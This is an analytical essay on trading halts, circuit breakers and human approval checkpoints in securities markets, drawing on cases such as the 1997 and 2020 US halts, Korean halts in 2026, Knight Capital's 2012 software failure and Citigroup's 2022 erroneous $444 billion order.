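The US market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading on 27 October 1997, for 30 minutes from 2:36 p.m., after the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%. When trading resumed, the index fell about another 200 points and reached the next threshold at 3:30 p.m., which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low, because the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945 and there was little sign that the market was short of liquidity. The Working Group describes a common view that the small gap between thresholds, and the threat of closure at the next one, may have added to the selling after the first halt.

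China introduced a similar market-wide rule in January 2016. According to MIT Sloan, the business school that employs one of the researchers behind *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the rule had a 5% threshold and stopped trading on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, dates the halts to 4 and 7 January. The authorities then quickly abolished the rule. The rule also had a 7% threshold, and a US advisory subcommittee later cited some evidence that selling had intensified as prices approached it, because people wanted to trade before the market closed.

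In the example of the five funds, closing the market for the day would raise every penalty, since a fund that can't sell that day is usually in more trouble than one that must wait 15 minutes. If the threshold for closing is only two percentage points below the one for the first halt, a closure also looks likely as soon as the first halt ends. The US rule now leaves six points between its first two thresholds, and neither closes the market for the day.

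Tunisia still has thresholds two percentage points apart. Trading stops for an hour at 3%, and the session ends at 5%. The Tunis exchange closed early on 28 July 2026, and allAfrica's *Tunis Exchange Halts Trading After Market Drop Triggers Circuit Break* infers that the fall had passed 5%.

These episodes suggest that closely spaced thresholds are a bad design, but they don't measure the magnet effect, because a market with enough bad news to fall 5% may well fall 7% without a circuit breaker. Chen and colleagues' work is more informative because they predict what should happen before a halt and report that their own data support the predictions.

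### The four halts of March 2020

The US market-wide rule did not stop trading again until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in eight trading days. The table shows how far the S&P 500 had fallen from the previous day's close.

| Date in 2020 | Start of the 7% halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
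| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon moved less from second to second. A World Federation of Exchanges study similarly found, according to DerivSource, that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed.

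Exchanges run the halts, so these findings are partly assessments of their own work. More importantly, neither finding shows what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so volatility would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The Working Group is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its analysis compares the later volatility with the rest of that turbulent spring, but its conclusions compare it with January, before the crisis.

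The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. One of its arguments, that the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold, is weak because the magnet effect concerns selling before a halt. The better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and from 18 March, when the fall took about two hours. Shortly before the halt on 18 March, the quantities on offer at the best prices were close to January levels for most groups of securities, so traders had not withdrawn as Subrahmanyam's argument predicts. On 16 March the halt came a second after the opening, which left no time for a rush to sell during normal trading hours.

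This automatic rule still had a manual step. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the stock exchanges' halt messages directly, so its staff joined a conference call, waited for the announcement and then stopped trading in stock-index futures by hand. The staff had nothing to decide, so this step only added delay. It took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the gap.

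### Seoul in 2026

The Korea Exchange has used its market-wide circuit breaker much more often in 2026. The rule stops trading for 20 minutes if the main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% below the previous close for one minute. The halt on 6 November was the year's tenth according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), or the eleventh according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026).

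On that day the KOSPI opened 2.24% down and had fallen 8.52% by 9:03 a.m. International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports a maximum fall of 8.7% and a closing loss of 6.02%, so almost all of the fall came before the halt. That pattern fits a successful pause, but the government also held an emergency meeting that day, which may have helped. In July the exchange had to stop trading on the 28th and again on the 29th. The first halt may have steadied prices that day, but it did not settle investors' doubts about spending on AI.

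If trading reaches a threshold ten times in a year, that threshold probably no longer marks an emergency. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make up more than half of the KOSPI, so bad news about memory chips can stop trading in hundreds of unrelated companies. Approval limits that a firm sets in calm times have the same weakness.

South Korea also has a "sidecar" rule that suspends only program trading, in which computers trade baskets of shares. The suspension lasts five minutes and begins when a major stock-index future has been down at least 5% for one minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes its use on 23 November, for the second session in a row.

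The sidecar did not stop the fall on 7 July. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026), a broker's report, says that the exchange suspended program sell orders at 10:23 a.m. and had to stop all trading at 1:51 p.m. If automated selling were the main cause of these falls, the sidecar should often stop them. This one case does not rule out that the sidecar slowed the decline, but the fall evidently did not depend on programs alone.

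### Pauses in single stocks

Single-stock pauses happen often enough for researchers to compare many of them. Hautsch and Horvath studied 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, under limit up-limit down and the simpler rule that preceded it. Stocks paused under limit up-limit down averaged 4.6 pauses a year, and one stock had 107.

The researchers compared what happened around the pauses with what happened around similar price moves in the same stocks before the rules existed. Comparing paused stocks with others would be misleading, because pauses happen only when prices are already moving sharply.

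Hautsch and Horvath's results support both sides of the theory. When a pause rule was in force, some traders began to bid against the price move even before the pause, apparently because they felt better protected, and more did so during it. The prices implied by traders' orders settled soon after the pause began, which suggests that the existence of a pause may matter more than its length. But volatility and trading volume rose before the pause and stayed higher for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. In the published version (2019), they conclude that pauses help the market find a price but do not "cool off" trading.

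Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reach a more favourable conclusion about pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using about 873,000 daily records for 500 large companies from 2014 to 2021. Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen, so similar stocks can need different percentage moves to trigger a pause. If the limit is ¥30 for both, a ¥1,000 stock must move 3% but a ¥2,000 stock only 1.5%. The researchers could therefore compare similar stocks when one was more likely to pause for a reason unrelated to news about the company.

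They found that pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. During a pause, traders placed orders against the price move. On 13 March 2020, for example, orders for Toyota at 9:00 a.m. implied an opening price of ¥5,850. The exchange delayed the opening until 9:09, when the shares started trading at ¥5,926, about 1.3% higher. The benefits were largest in less frequently traded stocks and smaller in volatile stocks that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling.

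Kasahara and Yamada suspect that the market changed in other ways between the periods before and after the US rules, and that these changes distorted the earlier results. Both studies could still be right, because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has a pause rule with one that doesn't, so their estimate includes any rush to trade before the threshold is reached. Kasahara and Yamada compare stocks that are all subject to the rule, so their estimate mainly measures the effect of a particular pause. A rule could raise volatility because traders anticipate a pause, even if each pause lowers volatility once it starts.

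The Tokyo and US pauses also differ. Most Tokyo pauses delay the morning opening, before continuous trading starts, and end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The median pause lasts three minutes. A US pause interrupts continuous trading and lasts at least five minutes, whether or not buyers have arrived. The Tokyo results are therefore good evidence for a short delay that ends when its purpose is met, but weaker evidence for stopping a market in the middle of a fall.

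### Where the analogy with a human checkpoint breaks

An approval checkpoint at a firm has some of the same effects. Holding back a sale for a few minutes may give buyers time to arrive, and people inside the firm can respond to the threshold before they reach it. If orders above $50 million need approval, a trader in a hurry may send two orders of $25 million, and an employee in a purchasing department can split a large contract in the same way.

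The main benefit of an exchange halt is harder to reproduce with a firm's checkpoint, which leaves everyone else free to sell, as the private pauses of May 2010 did. Outsiders also cannot see an order waiting in an approval queue, so it gives them no signal to bid. But outsiders who don't know a firm's threshold cannot rush to trade ahead of it.

Exchanges halt trading automatically, based only on the size of a price move, whereas a human reviewer can ask what caused an order. That is the best argument for using a person, because the value of a pause depends heavily on whether the move is an overreaction.

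Older trading halts, which exchange officials called at their own discretion, are closer to a human checkpoint. Lee and colleagues compared such halts in New York with periods of uninterrupted trading in the same stocks, matched by time, length and price change, and found higher volume and volatility after the halts. Officials could respond to news that a match on price changes doesn't capture, and that news may have caused the later volatility, so the result doesn't show that they chose badly. But it also doesn't support the idea that human judgement makes a pause more calming.

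A US market-wide halt also ends at a known time. When trading stopped at 12:56:17 on 18 March 2020, the exchanges announced that it would resume at 1:11:17. Traders could plan around that time, but an order held at a firm's approval checkpoint waits until a reviewer gets to it.

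## Auctions run by people at the New York Stock Exchange

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a person can delay the opening of trading in a stock. Each listed stock has a designated market maker (DMM), a trader who is responsible for opening it and who buys or sells for their own firm when other traders' buy and sell orders do not balance. Nasdaq opens its stocks by computer, so the two exchanges offer a rough comparison between auctions with and without a human checkpoint.

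### How a stock opens

An opening auction collects orders before 9:30 a.m. and matches them at a single price. Suppose that at $40 a share, investors want to sell 100,000 shares but buy only 60,000, and that at $39 they want to buy and sell 80,000 each. A fully electronic auction would immediately open the stock at $39. A designated market maker (DMM) could buy some of the surplus, or wait while floor brokers, who represent clients in person at the exchange, look for more buyers. The stock might then open at $39.60.

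The designated market maker (DMM) considers electronic orders, their own firm's trading interest and orders brokers give by voice. Other traders see a summary that includes the likely opening price and the imbalance, which is the number of shares without a match.

A rule proposal from the exchange, published by the SEC (2016), describes how this worked in 2015. DMMs could open a stock electronically, but the exchange's software blocked them if the price had moved too far since the previous close or the auction was unusually large. For a $40 stock, the limit was $1. If the move reached $3, the DMM also had to publish an expected price range with a floor official's approval and then wait at least three minutes.

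DMMs also run the closing auction. *Vestigial Tails* (Murphy and Hu, 2020) puts closing auctions at about 10% of average trading volume across NYSE and Nasdaq. DMMs run another auction when a stock reopens after a limit up-limit down pause, but they need no prior approval for a price range and have no minimum wait.

### The late openings of 24 August 2015

Before the market opened on 24 August 2015, E-mini futures had fallen by their 5% limit, so the NYSE lifted the duty to publish price ranges. Otherwise, designated market makers (DMMs) would have had to publish them for 638 stocks, compared with about 15 on an average day that October. In a notice to traders the following week, NYSE (2015) explained that publishing ranges was meant for one or a few of a DMM's stocks, not for a market-wide move.

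This removed an approval step but left most of the manual work. The software still blocked electronic openings in about 1,700 stocks, more than half of the total, and DMMs chose to open others by hand. A research note by SEC staff, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the NYSE had opened 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. *Man vs Machine* (Comerford, 2015), a broker's comparison of the two exchanges, found that every Nasdaq company in the index opened within a second. One NYSE company took about 28 minutes to open.

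The NYSE stopped publishing imbalances at 9:35, so outsiders could no longer see the likely opening price of the stocks that most needed buyers. The cutoff probably mattered little on ordinary days, when most stocks had opened by then.

The slow manual openings also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. The breaker depends on the S&P 500 index, which used prices from each company's main exchange and so counted unopened NYSE stocks at Friday's closing price. The index's largest fall that day was 5.2%, although trades on other venues implied that the same basket of shares had fallen 8%. An index based on those trades would have passed the 7% threshold and triggered a halt. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt might have delayed the recovery.

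Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) had the most trouble. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly ETFs. As in the flash crash, market makers had less reliable prices for the funds' holdings, many of which had not opened on the NYSE. In a report quoted by the magazine Financial Advisor, the fund manager BlackRock called such delays particularly harmful because they add to uncertainty and alarm investors. BlackRock sells ETFs, so it had an interest in blaming the exchange.

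Late openings can't explain everything, though. Traders could still see prices for NYSE stocks on other exchanges, and SPY's largest fall, 7.8%, was close to the 8% fall in the live value of its holdings. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, although all its stocks opened on time.

Automatic rules also caused delays. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner as the New York Stock Exchange, limited the prices at which paused securities could reopen. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that Arca's reopening prices varied less than those on other exchanges, but that many orders went unfilled.

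### What the extra minutes bought

In Comerford's data, IBM's auction could have matched 114,200 shares at $143.75 at 9:30, leaving another 142,100 for sale without buyers. The DMM waited, and the stock opened just after 9:35 at $144.00, with 227,522 shares traded. The delay roughly doubled the volume at almost the same price, which helped sellers in a falling market. It is unclear how much the DMM contributed, since buyers might also have arrived during an automatic delay, as they did in Tokyo.

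Comerford also compared opening prices with prices at 10:00 across the S&P 1500, reasoning that a good opening price should need less correction. On 24 August, the average stock rose 1.49% between the open and 10:00 on the NYSE and 1.01% on Nasdaq. On three other volatile days, the average move was smaller on the NYSE, though moves there generally varied more from stock to stock. Comerford concludes that the advantages of human involvement are hard to identify.

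The test is somewhat unfair to the NYSE on 24 August. The market was near its low at 9:35, so a stock that opened then would probably have risen more by 10:00 than one that opened at 9:30, even if its DMM had chosen a perfect price. The two exchanges also list different companies. These figures are too crude to rule out a modest benefit, but any benefit must be weighed against a delay of several minutes in hundreds of stocks.

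### The floor closes in March 2020

The NYSE suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used the closure to measure what the floor contributes. They used difference-in-differences, which here meant comparing the change in affected stocks with the change in a control group over the same period. For example, if the gap between buying and selling prices rose from 4 to 9 cents in the affected stocks and from 4 to 8 cents in the control group, they would attribute one cent of the increase to the closure.

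Brogaard and colleagues found that the gap widened and pricing errors grew in the affected stocks relative to the control group. They conclude that floor traders are important contributors to market quality. An earlier version of the study also found higher volatility, according to the Eccles School, the business school where two of the researchers work.

The pandemic itself could also explain the difference. The floor closed three trading days after the last of that month's four market-wide halts, when trading was far from normal. The comparison removes any effect that was the same in both groups, but if the pandemic hit the affected stocks harder, the resulting difference would be wrongly attributed to the closure.

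The floor later reopened in two partial stages, which gave the researchers more dates to examine. The pandemic was not especially likely to change trading in the affected stocks on exactly those dates, so effects that followed the reopenings are harder to attribute to it. The stages also differed, which helped the researchers look for a mechanism. They suggest that meeting in person helps people pass on information. This evidence makes the pandemic a less convincing explanation for the whole result, though it could still account for part of it.

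The closure is a weaker test of human approval than it first appears. In its 2016 proposal, the NYSE expected DMMs to open every stock remotely, and therefore electronically, if its building became unavailable, so people may have remained part of the process after leaving the floor. A wider gap between buying and selling prices is also only indirect evidence about auctions, because that gap describes continuous trading.

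### The auctions that did not run in January 2023

On 24 January 2023 the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. In a statement published by Markets Media (2023), the exchange blamed a "manual error" in the configuration of its backup system. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) describes a longer chain of mistakes, though the exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings.

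The evening before, staff had turned on the backup trading system for maintenance. They meant to shut it down afterwards but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic check on the backup failed because the maintenance was incomplete and the backup was still running. Staff thought the unfinished maintenance was the only cause and marked the check as passed, without investigating fully or getting a supervisor's approval.

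Overnight, the backup sent empty quotes for the 2,824 securities to the national price feed. The main system classified a security as already opened if it had an earlier quote. Staff found the backup running, shut it down at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main system, but the same false information came back through the feed. At 9:30 the main system skipped the auctions and began continuous trading.

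Without an auction, the first trade in each security came from whatever orders remained, and that trade set the security's limit up-limit down band. Trading in 84 securities paused almost immediately because their first prices were so far from the wider market. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. The NYSE announced at 9:48 that all its systems were operational, but staff did not learn of the missing auctions until 10:09. Over 4,000 trades were later cancelled. The NYSE paid member firms more than $5.77 million for their losses and agreed to a $9 million penalty.

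The automatic check had worked, but staff treated it as a soft block and dismissed it. Their reason was plausible because one of the two faults was real and they already knew about it. The NYSE now requires a second approval before anyone marks a failed check as passed. A second person could easily accept the same explanation, so two other changes look more valuable: a separate check that the backup is off, and monitoring that confirms each auction has taken place.

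This failure can only loosely be blamed on having people run auctions, because an electronic exchange also needs staff to maintain its systems. DMMs helped fix the problem by running the auctions that reopened the 84 paused securities. But the exchange had made people responsible for every opening without giving its staff a routine way to check whether an auction had happened.

### How many stocks people can handle

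After August 2015 the NYSE reduced the number of stocks that people had to open by hand. The new rules, which the SEC (2016) approved in July 2016, let DMMs open a stock electronically if its price is within 4% of the reference price and the auction is not unusually large. On volatile days the price limit is 8% and there is no volume limit. A day counts as volatile if, for example, E-mini futures have moved 2% by 9:00 a.m.

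The effect on delay can be large because all the stocks are due to open at the same time. Suppose one person handles 50 stocks and needs 30 seconds to open each one by hand. The percentages below are the exchange's estimates of how many stocks exceeded the limits for electronic opening.

| Day and rules | Stocks over the limits | Manual openings out of 50 | Last stock opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average day in October 2015, old rules | 13.4% | 7 | 9:33:30 |
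| 24 August 2015, old rules | 58.4% | 29 | 9:44:30 |
| 24 August 2015, new rules | 19.1% | 10 | 9:35:00 |

Reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model also check fewer cases under pressure, but the NYSE decided in advance when to do so and tied the decision to a signal that everyone can see before the opening. This seems sensible because a stock that is down 5% is not suspicious when the whole market is down 5%, and flagging it mostly wastes a designated market maker's time.

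A more direct remedy is to change the price that the stock is compared with. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Sharpens Auction Price Calculations for Fairness* (2026) describes a rule filed in February 2026 that would use the price of the latest trade that morning, if there is one, instead of the previous close. A stock that had already fallen with the market before 9:30 would then be less likely to need special treatment.

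The NYSE's estimates suggest roughly when people become the bottleneck. The 2016 rules require a published price range when a stock is set to open more than 5% from its reference price, or 10% on volatile days. On 24 August the 5% threshold would have required 1,460 price ranges, which the exchange considered too many for DMMs to process in time. It thought DMMs could manage the 278 that the 10% threshold would have required, partly because it also cut the minimum wait to one minute. The old rules would have required 638, and the exchange had waived the duty to publish them. The exchange's judgement therefore implies a limit somewhere between 8% and 19% of stocks, although it based this on past data and did not test whether DMMs could handle 278.

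People seem most useful when a single stock has an unusually large auction. On normal days, the NYSE kept manual openings for auctions of more than 500,000 shares because they probably include very large orders, and floor brokers can ask other clients whether they want to take part. Software that uses only the orders already entered cannot do that. In a market-wide fall, brokers would have to find buyers for hundreds of stocks at once, while many of their clients are worried about the same news.

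## Knight Capital in 2012: people watching without a way to stop the system

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage and trading firm, bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. People at Knight and at the NYSE noticed within minutes, but the trading continued and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

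### How one server ran old code

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to trading venues until the parent order was filled.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still run, but without the count it would not stop when an order was full.

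In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so its customers could join an NYSE program for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that switches a function on. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server. The flag now switched on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

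From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees, about one a minute until the market opened at 9:30. Each referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they came in. Even an attentive reader might have missed the danger, because the message seemed to mean that Power Peg, a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, was off.

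### Forty-five minutes

During the 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders set off Power Peg. The router sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades totaling over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

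The SEC gives few times for the human response, so some of the timing here comes from press reports. Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in one account when the market opened. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that some employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers in the first minutes. It also reports that NYSE trading volume was 12% above its average for the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, exchange officials phoned Knight at about 9:35, and traders and supervisors there struggled to work out which system was at fault.

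Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly, which was a sensible first step because the software had launched that morning. But Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag now switched it on there too, and the flood of orders grew. The SEC does not say when the team removed the code. Trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58 at six times the average, possibly because of the attempted repair. It then dropped sharply and was close to normal by 10:15.

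It isn't clear who stopped the orders. The SEC writes only that Knight stopped sending them. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), a New York Times article, says the exchange shut down Knight's trading after about 45 minutes.

### Being alerted and being able to stop

To stop a faulty system, people have to notice that something is wrong, and they may also need to find the cause. Someone must then have the authority to shut the system down and a quick way to do it.

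The problem was detected despite Knight's poor monitoring tools. The firm's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades had taken place and generated no automatic alerts. It did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. During heavy trading, it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

Knight's staff failed to diagnose the fault. The positions were accumulating in what Knight called the 33 Account, which held unmatched trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The 97 emails referred to the router, but nobody used them to find the fault. A firm can stop its losses without knowing the cause only if it is willing to disconnect every system that might be responsible.

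Nobody at Knight had clear authority to disconnect the system. The firm had no supervisory procedures for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, an engineer who suspects a fault must either take a large broker out of the market on a suspicion or spend another few minutes looking for the cause, and most people would probably keep looking. The exchange was also limited in what it could do, because its powers mostly depended on large price swings and Knight's fault first showed up as unusual volume. The circuit breakers for single stocks did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading.

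The evidence that Knight had no way to stop the system is weaker. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt the router in response to the router's own abnormal activity, but that doesn't prove there was no switch. Somebody could presumably have unplugged the servers, and traders elsewhere told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms normally have a command that halts trading at once. Knight may have lacked a fast and agreed way to stop, rather than any physical way at all.

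*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against using the SEC's order to explain the accident. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. A list of what staff failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and the order contains almost nothing about what the engineers saw or considered. That is a good reason for caution about whether hesitation or a missing control caused more of the delay. It matters less for the missing automatic limits, because their absence doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking.

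### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman give nearly the same figure in *Preventing Crashes*. The table assumes that Knight lost money at this rate throughout.

| Trading stops after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
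| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |

The assumption probably understates the value of stopping early. Trading volume was much closer to normal in the first few minutes than at 9:58, so Knight had probably built up less than a ninth of its final position by 9:35. The loss also depended on the price Knight got for the shares. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount, and a smaller position would have been easier to sell at a fair price.

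A needless stop would have cost Knight far less than the fault did. Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, or about $0.7 million per hour of trading. If stopping at 9:35 would have avoided a loss of $409 million, taking the whole firm off the market for an hour was worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 0.2%. Staff could not have known that so much was at stake, but even for a loss of $20 million, the threshold is only about 3.4%. A call from the exchange about strange trading in dozens of stocks surely put the chance of a fault higher than that. The calculation leaves out customers who might leave after a false alarm, though several large ones left after the real fault.

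IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reports that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected to kill switches run by the market because they might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part has a fault. Given the figures above, Knight should have accepted a full stop. His objection is still a good argument for giving each system its own switch, because people hesitate less when a stop interrupts less trading. The router accounted for roughly 1% of US share trading, a tenth of the firm's total, so a separate switch for it would have spared most of Knight's trading.

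### Limits that must act without a person

A rule against this kind of accident already existed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, it would already have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

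The rule therefore requires automatic controls that reject certain orders before they leave the firm:

- orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the firm itself past a preset capital limit
- orders outside set limits on price or size, whether a single order breaks the limit or several do so together over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that would break other trading rules, such as those on trading halts

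Brokers must apply the credit and capital limits to orders sent, because exposure would build up if they waited for trades to complete. They may discount orders that are unlikely to trade if they have a sound model for doing so.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that manual checks can replace these controls only if no electronic system is involved before the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by phone, writes it on paper and trades in person. Sending a bad order and immediately trying to cancel it doesn't comply, since the order may trade first.

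People choose the limits. When a credit or capital limit blocks an order, they may raise the limit, but they must record why. At least once a year, they must also review whether the controls still make sense, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so stopping at that point might have limited the loss to around $140,000. The account also held other positions, and a limit that low might have blocked some legitimate trading.

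The human review that the rule required also failed. Knight's staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that the controls complied, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that each worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

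### Could someone have approved the orders first?

Having a person approve customers' orders before they reached the router would not have prevented the loss. The 212 parent orders were small and genuine, so a careful reviewer should have approved every one. The fault occurred later, when the router split them up.

Having a person approve each child order would not have worked. The router's orders produced about 1,500 trades a second, and a reviewer who spent one second on each of the 4 million trades would have needed 46 days without a break. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so most of them would not have looked suspicious. In the break-even test, h (the share of wrong orders that the reviewer stops) would therefore have been close to zero even with unlimited time.

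Only the totals were abnormal, with each customer order leading to nearly 19,000 trades on average. Software can easily add up the child orders for each parent order and block the next one when the total exceeds what the customer asked for. The SEC said one of the controls Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router. Once such a limit has stopped the router, a person can usefully decide whether to restart it, and has time to do so because the losses are no longer growing.

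Human approval would have been more useful before the new code went live. Whether all eight servers had the same code was a yes-or-no question, and Knight had several days to check. The SEC argues that a second technician could have found the missed server, but one who trusted the first technician might have signed off without looking. A program that compared the code on all eight servers would have been more reliable, and a person could then have decided whether to launch based on the results.

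## Citigroup in 2020 and 2022: approvals given without noticing the error

Unlike Knight Capital, Citigroup's London trading business had limits that could block faulty orders. On 2 May 2022, they stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion sale of shares, but a trader approved the rest, which was still more than 3,000 times the intended size. In August 2020, three people had approved a mistaken payment by Citigroup to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In both cases, the people who approved the transaction missed errors that look obvious afterwards.

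The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the fullest accounts of the 2022 sale. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. Citigroup settled with both regulators and paid fines of about £61.6 million in total.

### A number in the wrong field

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

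The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field on the screen and not at the others, which showed the correct total. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 instead. The field therefore showed the mistaken entry with a minus sign, −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. A system that treated a missing price as a failed check would have avoided this.

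At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft block with one click, and chose to override. Fortune (2024) describes 711 separate pop-ups, which would make the trader seem far more reckless.

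One soft block applied to any basket above $100 million. It triggered, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final screen to confirm 291 orders worth about $196 billion.

### Where the $444 billion went

The hard blocks rejected orders for any single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The table uses the FCA's figures to show how the rest of the basket moved through Citigroup's systems.

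| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the final confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

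According to an FCA press release (2024), controls blocked $255 billion and $189 billion went to the algorithm. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the $255 billion, and the next system rejected the other $7 billion because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the orders, which probably explains the gap of that size in the last three rows of the table.

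The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, so in nearly 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had accepted. That slow pace gave the trader time to find the mistake. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

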